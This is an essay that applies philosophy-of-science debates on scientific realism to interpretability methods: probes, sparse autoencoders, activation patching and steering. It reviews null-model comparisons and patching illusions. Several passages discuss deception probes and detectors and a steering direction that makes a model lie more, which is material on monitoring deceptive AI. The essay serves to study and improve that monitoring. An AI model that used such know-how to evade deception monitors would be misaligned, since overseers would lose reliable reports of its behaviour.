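It is also much easier to identify which parts of a theory were responsible for its success once we know which ones survived. Maxwell would hardly have agreed that the ether contributed nothing to his. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that if scientists cannot identify the responsible parts at the time, selective realism doesn't help them decide what to believe now. Vickers (2013) adds new historical challenges to selective realism and considers a method for identifying in advance at least some of the posits that don't contribute to a theory's success.

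Early quantum theory provides an especially awkward case for selective realism. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld calculated the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines by assuming that electrons follow elliptical orbits. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory gives the same energy levels without such orbits, and it relies on electron spin, which Sommerfeld did not know about. A selective realist has to find something in Sommerfeld's derivation that survives in Dirac's, and it is not obvious what.

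Selective realism separates a deception probe's direction from its label, because the probe's score is calculated from the direction and the activation, without the word "deception". Good test results therefore give the label little support beyond the kinds of text in the test. This is how Jayabahu's "truth" probe could do so well on conversations with allies while tracking something other than truth.

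### Structure

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that we should believe what a successful theory says about structure, meaning the relations that its equations describe, and stay neutral about what stands in those relations. His main example was Fresnel's account of how much light a surface reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the beams, Fresnel derived:

$$\frac{R}{I} = -\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

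Here $I$ and $R$ are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected light, and $i$ and $r$ are the angles that the incoming and refracted beams make with the perpendicular. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45°, $r$ is about 28° and $R/I$ is about −0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the energy. Fresnel took the amplitudes to measure movements of the ether. In Maxwell's theory they measure the strength of an electric field, and the equation is the same.

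Other parts of ether physics did not carry over. Laudan mentions claims about the ether's density and compressibility, which have no counterpart in a theory without an ether. He also insists that a genuine realist wants later theories to preserve the entities as well as the mathematics.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection in 1928, against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. If we claim only that *some* things stand in *some* relations with a certain structure, we claim almost nothing, because we can define relations with that structure on any collection with enough members. To make a substantial claim, a structural realist must add to the equations by specifying which relations count.

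### Manipulation

In 1983, Ian Hacking argued for entity realism, the view that scientists have good reason to believe something exists when they can use it as a tool to investigate something else, even if their theories of it keep changing. He became convinced that electrons are real when a physicist told him about an experiment to look for quarks on a small ball of niobium. The experimenters changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons.

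Priestley is a problem for Hacking's argument from manipulation, since he turned calx into lead using what he took to be phlogiston. Hacking could reply that Priestley was manipulating something real, hydrogen, and misdescribed it. That seems right, but it means successful manipulation shows only that something is there. The closest equivalent in interpretability is steering. If adding a direction reliably makes a model lie more, the experimenter has found something that affects lying, but could still be as wrong about what it is as Priestley was.

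### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Scientists usually support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that it often was not, because scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of a quite different theory that their evidence supported about as well as the one they chose, and that later scientists adopted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's. He concludes that we are probably missing such alternatives to today's fundamental theories too.

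The ether fits this pattern, since no physicist in 1880 had thought of special relativity. Caloric fits it less well, because physicists already had the idea that heat is motion.

Critics reply that science now has many more people exploring many more ideas, so the failures of a few Victorian biologists are weak evidence about science today. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants discourage unusual ideas. Neither side has a good way to measure how many alternatives go unconceived. Evidence like Perrin's gives more protection against unconceived alternatives, because any alternative to atoms would have to explain why so many methods gave similar values for Avogadro's number.

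Interpretability researchers have had little time to think of alternative hypotheses, so when Kumar compares four hypotheses about how a network encodes deception, even the best one may be wrong.

### How many candidates were real to begin with?

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that the pessimistic induction rests on a statistical mistake. Laudan listed false theories that succeeded, but to know whether success is a good test of truth, we also need to know how many false theories failed. If nearly all the theories scientists try are false, most successful theories can be false even when success is a good test.

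Pollanen's arithmetic for significance tests is one case of this, and Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let $R$ mean that a candidate posit is real and $S$ that it passes some test:

$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(S \mid R)\,P(R) + P(S \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose 5% of candidates are real, and that real ones pass 95% of the time and unreal ones 10% of the time. Out of 2,000 candidates, 100 are real and 95 of those pass. Of the 1,900 unreal ones, 190 pass. So only 95 of the 285 that pass are real, or one in three. If half the candidates had been real to begin with, the same test would give:

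$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.90$$

The same test would produce Laudan's ratio of six to one if about one candidate in 58 were real, so his list is compatible with success being good evidence that a candidate is real.

The no-miracles argument has the same gap. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that false theories rarely succeed ($P(S \mid \text{not } R)$ is low). We can't conclude from this that most successful theories are true without also knowing the base rate, $P(R)$. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made this point against both sides in 2004. Nobody knows the base rate for scientific theories, and it isn't even clear how to count them. Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular posits, such as Perrin's argument for atoms.

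Interpretability researchers are somewhat better placed because they can estimate parts of the formula. They can run a test on a null model to roughly estimate how often unreal candidates pass. They can also run it on a small network built to contain a known feature to roughly estimate how often real candidates pass, though a large network may behave differently. The base rate is harder to estimate and depends on where the candidates came from. Someone who searches tens of thousands of SAE latents for anything related to deception should probably start with a lower base rate than someone who has independent reason to expect a particular feature.

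A positive result from a second test of the same quality would raise the one-in-three chance to about 83%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two probes trained on the same flawed dataset will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them adds much less evidence.

### Doing without belief

Bas van Fraassen rejects the demand for an explanation in premise 4. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that their claims about observable things are true. A scientist can accept a theory and use it to design experiments while remaining agnostic about the unobservable things it describes. Van Fraassen compared the success of science to natural selection. Scientists drop theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed.

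This explains why the surviving theories have worked so far, but not why any particular one keeps making correct new predictions. A club that admits only fast runners will have fast members, but its admissions policy does not explain why any of them is fast. Van Fraassen would say that we are not entitled to an explanation of a particular theory's continued success, and this is his real disagreement with the realists.

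Critics have also attacked van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable. He counted Jupiter's moons as observable, because an astronaut close enough could see them unaided, but not electrons. The line is harder to apply to neural networks. Researchers can read and alter every number in a network exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, yet the paper compares features to subatomic particles, "unseen entities that we must posit and discover". Van Fraassen would have no reason to doubt that the "deception" direction exists or that projections onto it predict lies. He could use it in an alarm, and would suspend judgement only about whether it represents deception.

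### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which have no mass and no parts but can be located and used by physicists. He thought philosophers were wrong to assume that beliefs must be either as real as viruses or as unreal as banshees. He then asked what it takes for a pattern to be real.

His main example is a set of six images, each 90 dots wide and 10 high. A program printed five black bars in each and added random noise, from 1% in the cleanest to 50% in the noisiest. We can send any of these images by listing the colour of all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. For a nearly clean image, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

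Listing exceptions one by one takes about 10 bits each, so it stops saving anything at about 90 exceptions. Noisier images need a better code. If the noise flips each dot with probability $p$, information theory puts the average cost of recording the flips at no less than:

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits}$$

The bars themselves add only a short, fixed description to the following figures.

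| Dots flipped | Minimum bits for the noise | Saving on 900 bits, before describing the bars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50% the bars are gone, even though the same program made the image. A pattern can therefore be real when many dots don't fit it, but it stops being real when it no longer helps describe the dots.

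Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using the simple bars and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much harder to calculate, but he is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich. Each has made a different trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, so Dennett sees no need to call one pattern real and the other an illusion.

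Dennett argues that beliefs are real in this sense. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict from what they see and want that they will duck, but calculating this from their neurons would be hopeless. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replied that selection and learning can produce orderly behaviour without any internal copy of the rule it follows, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

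How much this criterion establishes depends on how much people claim about the concept. The caloric theory also described many measurements more briefly, so there was a real pattern in how heat behaves. But chemists claimed that caloric was an indestructible fluid, which was false however well the theory compressed the measurements. Dennett can defend beliefs as real partly because he claims so little about what they are.

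Some philosophers still find his criterion too weak. Millhouse (2021) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it. If a short program can do the interpreting, the system has the pattern in a strong sense. By this standard, a simple probe that reads a property off a network is better evidence that the network has the property than a large, flexible probe, which may be doing most of the computation itself.

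### Real patterns in language models

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Anyone who knows that "keys" is the subject can predict this without looking at the model's activations. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the correct verb the higher probability in nearly all sentences like this one. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that "subject" names a real pattern in both people and models, even if neither has a built-in mechanism for it.

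The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, including the philosopher Millière. He agrees with much of it but thinks "real pattern" is too generous a standard, because many stable statistical regularities would meet it. He wants to know which algorithm the model runs, meaning what it represents at each step and how it gets to the next. An experimenter can test a hypothesis about this by running the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then copying the part of the activation thought to encode the subject's number from the second run into the first. If the model uses that part to choose the verb, it should now give "is" a higher probability than "are", and similar swaps should work across many sentences.

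Millière acknowledges a problem much like Newman's. Any network can be said to run any algorithm if the way of matching the network's states to the algorithm's steps is contrived enough. He would allow only fairly simple matchings and require the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the pattern is in the sentences that people and models produce or in the processes that produce them. They also use one of Dennett's own examples, the Game of Life, against Futrell and Mahowald. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid, and an observer can predict a great deal by tracking them instead of the cells. In this example, a simple underlying rule produces the complicated behaviour. If language is similar, formal grammar may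 be the underlying rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald had treated it as a summary of something messier.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. You believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though you may never have thought about it, so probably no particular item in your head is that belief. Attributing the belief to you still helps predict what you will say and do. They think grammatical concepts may be real in the same way, without corresponding to any single mechanism. They share Millière's interest in experiments on a model's internals, but are less confident that the results will show cleanly which algorithm the model uses, partly because a flexible enough method can find structure that is not there.

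This is a reasonable defence of "subject" and perhaps of "belief", which can be useful descriptions of behaviour whatever produces it. It is a much weaker defence of "feature". When researchers say that a deception feature made a model lie, they are making a claim about the model's internal processes, which a pattern in its answers cannot establish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the model's own. Dennett's criterion requires only the first kind, and many quite different mechanisms could satisfy it.

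## Can a concept pass its tests when the network does not use it?

A claim about a feature describes what happens inside a network, so a network that lacks the feature or never uses it should fail the test for it. Many standard tests don't meet this requirement. Networks with random weights can pass some of them, and an intervention can change a model's output through a direction the model had not been using.

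### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. A scan measures so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

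*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers replaced all its weights with random ones, so the network could not have learned anything about sentiment. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most, projected the averages onto them, and checked whether the projections correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. A probe trained on the averages also predicted sentiment better than chance.

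The correlations would probably disappear under a threshold that accounts for the number of tests, like the one used in genome scans. The probe is a harder problem because its success probably isn't due to chance. A random BERT still gives each word its own list of numbers, the same list every time, so the averages carry some information about which words a sentence contains. A probe can use that information to learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

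### Comparing with a null model

Guesswork is the wrong standard for such a probe, since a probe on a random network beats it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a comparison with null models instead:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen, and compute it for the trained network. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Build $B$ null models by giving the same architecture new random weights.
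3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model, which for a probe means training a new probe, and record the score $T_b$.
4. Work out how often a null model does at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 null models match the trained network, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

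The researchers applied this test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 null models with random weights. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the null models. This doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, because its advantage over the null models grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it. But anyone who had compared the probes only with guessing would have credited training with accuracy that random weights also provide.

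Probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) beat the null models only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and that identity survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment used place names and Pythia 160M, a small open model, and this time training made a clear difference. A probe predicted each place's latitude and longitude. The null models kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors the network looks up for each token before the first layer, and randomised the layers above them. The probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers raised it slightly, which put the final layers about 25 standard deviations above the null models. The trained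 layers add some information about geography, but most of what the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

The right null model depends on the claim being tested. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything to the result, while randomising all weights except the embeddings tests whether training the layers above them did. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is fitting noise. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons matter, but it would be a poor null for a linear probe, which can do equally well after the rotation.

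*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also sorts the ways in which an explanation can fail into four kinds:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Ordinary statistics, such as error bars and corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly | Reporting how much error remains |
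| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Null models, in many cases |

In the random BERT example, the uncorrected correlations contain estimation error. Taking the probe's success to mean that the network computes sentiment adds a mismatch between measurement and claim. The researchers consider non-identifiability the most fundamental problem because neither larger samples nor null models remove it.

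### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE might seem safer than a probe, since nobody tells it what to look for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on several models from the Pythia family, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest they used with 6.9 billion. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

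- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar random model that keeps the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice

They then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of what they had in common. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the latent. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUC, where guessing would again score 0.5.

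On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In smaller models the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier experiment on single-layer transformers also found a clear gap. So the score can sometimes separate trained networks from random ones, but it does this worst in the largest models Heap and colleagues tried, which are the closest to the ones people want to interpret.

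What do SAEs find in a random network? Mostly individual words, it seems. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share $p_i$ of its total activity falls on token $i$, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay low. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score without reflecting anything the network learned.

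A simple calculation suggests why random layers leave so much for an SAE to find. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives:

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse list is still there, and only the directions have changed. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In toy experiments, data sometimes looked sparser after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

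SAE latents in a random transformer can track something real, because the network carries information about which word it has just processed. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found anything more, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Results may also differ for data other than ordinary text. In an earlier study of models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

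### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the network unchanged. They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. These settings matched the way the data was made, so if SAEs can find features at all, they should find them here.

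Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Recovery was measured by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the SAE's decoder, which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

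When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to find them.

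Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real networks. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. A design can reconstruct well without finding the right directions because there are so many ways to combine 20 of 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions.

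These features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again performed best, and the other designs reconstructed well but matched the true directions poorly.

For real activations nobody has the list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which part of the SAE could not learn, or could learn only a little:

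- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so it is largely a matter of chance which texts activate a latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction starts out random and may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting point has to remain at least 0.8. The encoder learns freely.

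Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the interpretability test, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. In the probing test, the experimenters picked the latent whose activity differed most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. In the editing test, they tried to change one fact and leave related facts intact. For example, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

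The baselines came very close to the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these figures appear to come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The separate results for the BatchTopK design are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
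| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on interpretability and editing, is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature's direction lying within reach of one of the latents is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can learn a good deal about a feature without matching it exactly. A direction $d$ with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ has the form:

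$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

Here $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large almost every direction is nearly at right angles to $r$. So $d$ can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature's direction, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions.

The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, so it also affects the interpretability scores. Two of the baselines have a normally trained encoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. That is more than one might expect from random weights, but far less than with the trained SAE.

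The editing scores need a similar correction. They average success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to failure. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the baselines again came close to the trained SAEs, but all of them scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as an edit that did nothing.

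Some of the remaining gaps were more than noise. Over three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

The probing result holds up best against these objections. Random directions with a learned encoder scored 0.69, and even latents with random encoders scored 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that these scores are due to the size of the SAE, since some of its tens of thousands of latents are bound to track sentiment or profession by chance. If so, finding one latent that predicts a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has discovered that concept in the network. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An SAE that beat the baselines by a wide margin would have better evidence in its favour than any they tested.

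### How patching can create an effect

Most of these tests look for correlations. Hacking's argument from manipulation suggests a more demanding test, which is to change the supposed feature and check whether the behaviour changes with it. Activation patching does this by copying part of an activation from one run of the model into another, as in Millière's proposed experiment on "The keys to the cabinet".

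To patch along a single direction $v$ of length one, the experimenter takes the projection from the other run and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was. If $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ the one in the other run:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

If the output changes as it would if the feature had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the feature along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave a tiny counterexample. Their network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. It then multiplies them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$ and adds up the results:

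$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The network returns its input. The first hidden unit varies but has an output weight of zero, so it does not affect the output. The second has an output weight of 2 but never varies. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Now suppose that the input is 3, so the hidden values are $(3, 0, 3)$, and that we patch in values from a run with the input 5, where they are $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the first unit alone gives $(5, 0, 3)$ and an output of 3. Patching the second alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. But consider the direction halfway between the two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so patching adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$:

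$$(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3), \qquad 0 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 = 5$$

The output is now 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch used that difference to push the second unit to a value it never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

There is a serious objection to this example, and Makelov and colleagues concede it in a footnote. The labels depend on the choice of axes. Instead of the three units, we could describe the same hidden space with the directions $(1, 1, 0)$, $(1, -1, 2)$ and $(-1, 1, 1)$, which are also at right angles to one another. The hidden values vary along $(1, -1, 2)$, but it has no effect on the output, since $0 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 2 = 0$. They never vary along $(-1, 1, 1)$, though a change there would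 affect the output. That leaves $(1, 1, 0)$ to carry all the information from input to output. The third unit is now the suspicious one, because it is a sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction:

$$(0, 0, 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(1, -1, 2) + (-1, 1, 1)\right]$$

The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Makelov and colleagues answer that real networks have non-arbitrary divisions. Redescribing their real examples in this way would require mixing activations from different components of the model.

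Makelov and colleagues' main example from a real model uses GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that others in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in a block of layer 8 that seemed to contribute nothing. They used a search procedure that adjusts a direction until patching along it, with values from a second run, makes the model prefer "John". The second run used the same text with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John".

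The block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before passing them on, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split the direction they found into a part that can affect the rest of the network and a part that cannot. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would leave the two names equally likely.

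| What the experimenters patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction they had found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the network can receive | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that it cannot receive | 0% | 0% |

Before patching, the model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Yet patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the correct answer. Removing a part of the direction that has no effect on its own also eliminates most of the direction's effect. Both findings are what we would expect from the toy example.

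Patching can also succeed because the network does use the direction being patched. The same search, applied to the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to), found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7% and changed 74.8% of answers. With the direction's inert part removed, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

Alternatively, the block may contain two representations of name order that normally cancel each other, and the patch disturbs only one. Makelov and colleagues agree that this reading describes the same mathematics. They find it hard to believe because, by their argument, nearly every such block between two communicating components would then contain a cancelling pair.

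In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network supports the first point, since its third unit, an obviously good explanation, fails the test under a different choice of axes. But this doesn't explain the figures for GPT-2, where a direction had a far larger effect than the whole block that contains it. Whether or not we call that result an illusion, it is weak evidence that GPT-2 normally uses the direction.

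The same mathematics may explain why a small change to a layer's weights could make a language model state a different fact, even when researchers' other evidence indicated that the fact was stored elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, so we can't tell from a successful edit where the model stored the fact.

Intervention tests also need null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers matched network states to the steps of an algorithm so flexibly that patching appeared to confirm the algorithm in random networks.

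### Steering that works on average

Steering is a simpler intervention with a different weakness. A steering vector may shift a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual inputs.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. The experiments used Llama 2 7B-Chat, a model from 2023, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The method takes pairs of activations, one in which the model shows the behaviour ($h_i^+$) and one in which it does not ($h_i^-$), and averages the differences:

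$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way as their average. This makes sense geometrically, since the average of equally large differences split evenly between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.71 to each. Steering also worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were well separated along $v$.

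Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit another. The model might process the questions in one set in largely unrelated ways, in which case the label groups several behaviours and no geometry would represent them as one concept. A correlation between agreement and reliability is consistent with both explanations. The first might call for a more flexible method and the second for a narrower concept.

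Braun also trained vectors with seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that its vector is *the* direction for a behaviour.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, find similar problems across research on interventions. Changing one supposed feature often affects several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and very different features can influence the same behaviour. They argue that a claim about a feature is useful for debugging a model only if it names a stable component, predicts the effect of intervening on it, and specifies in advance what would count as failure, conditions that many current claims do not meet.

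### What each test supports

Each of these tests supports a claim, though often a smaller one than researchers would like to make.

| Result | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats guesswork | Someone can read the property from the activations | The input may supply it without help from training |
| A probe beats a suitable null model | The trained part of the network makes the property easier to read | The network may not use it |
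| An SAE clearly beats frozen baselines | What the SAE learned improves the score | Its latents may not be the network's own features |
| Steering or patching changes the behaviour | The direction can affect the behaviour | The network may not normally use this route |
| Patching still works without the inert part, over the range of values the network normally produces | The network probably uses the direction on inputs like these | The label may be wrong, or the result may not extend to other inputs |

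Even the strongest result in the table does not settle whether the label is right, as with Jayabahu's "truth" probe. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el" could be responding to doctors or to men, though only a response to doctors would be evidence of bias. To find out which, an experimenter has to use sentences about doctors who are not men or men who are not doctors.

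Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend this kind of variation for most methods. They advise researchers to run every method on null models, follow probes with interventions, repeat patching with different sets of prompts, and test steering on a range of benchmarks. They also warn that a study can satisfy every item on such a list and still be wrong.

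How much evidence a researcher needs that the model uses a concept depends on what the concept is for. A deception detector can rely on a direction in the model's activations that the model ignores, as long as the detector keeps working on new kinds of text. But a company that wants to remove the direction to stop the model from deceiving people needs evidence that the model uses it.

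## If several different sets of features fit a network equally well, is any of them the real one?

Suppose a network processes pictures of coloured shapes. There are three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and the network has one direction for each. An SAE trained on its activations could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Or it could learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Either SAE would rebuild every activation perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith.

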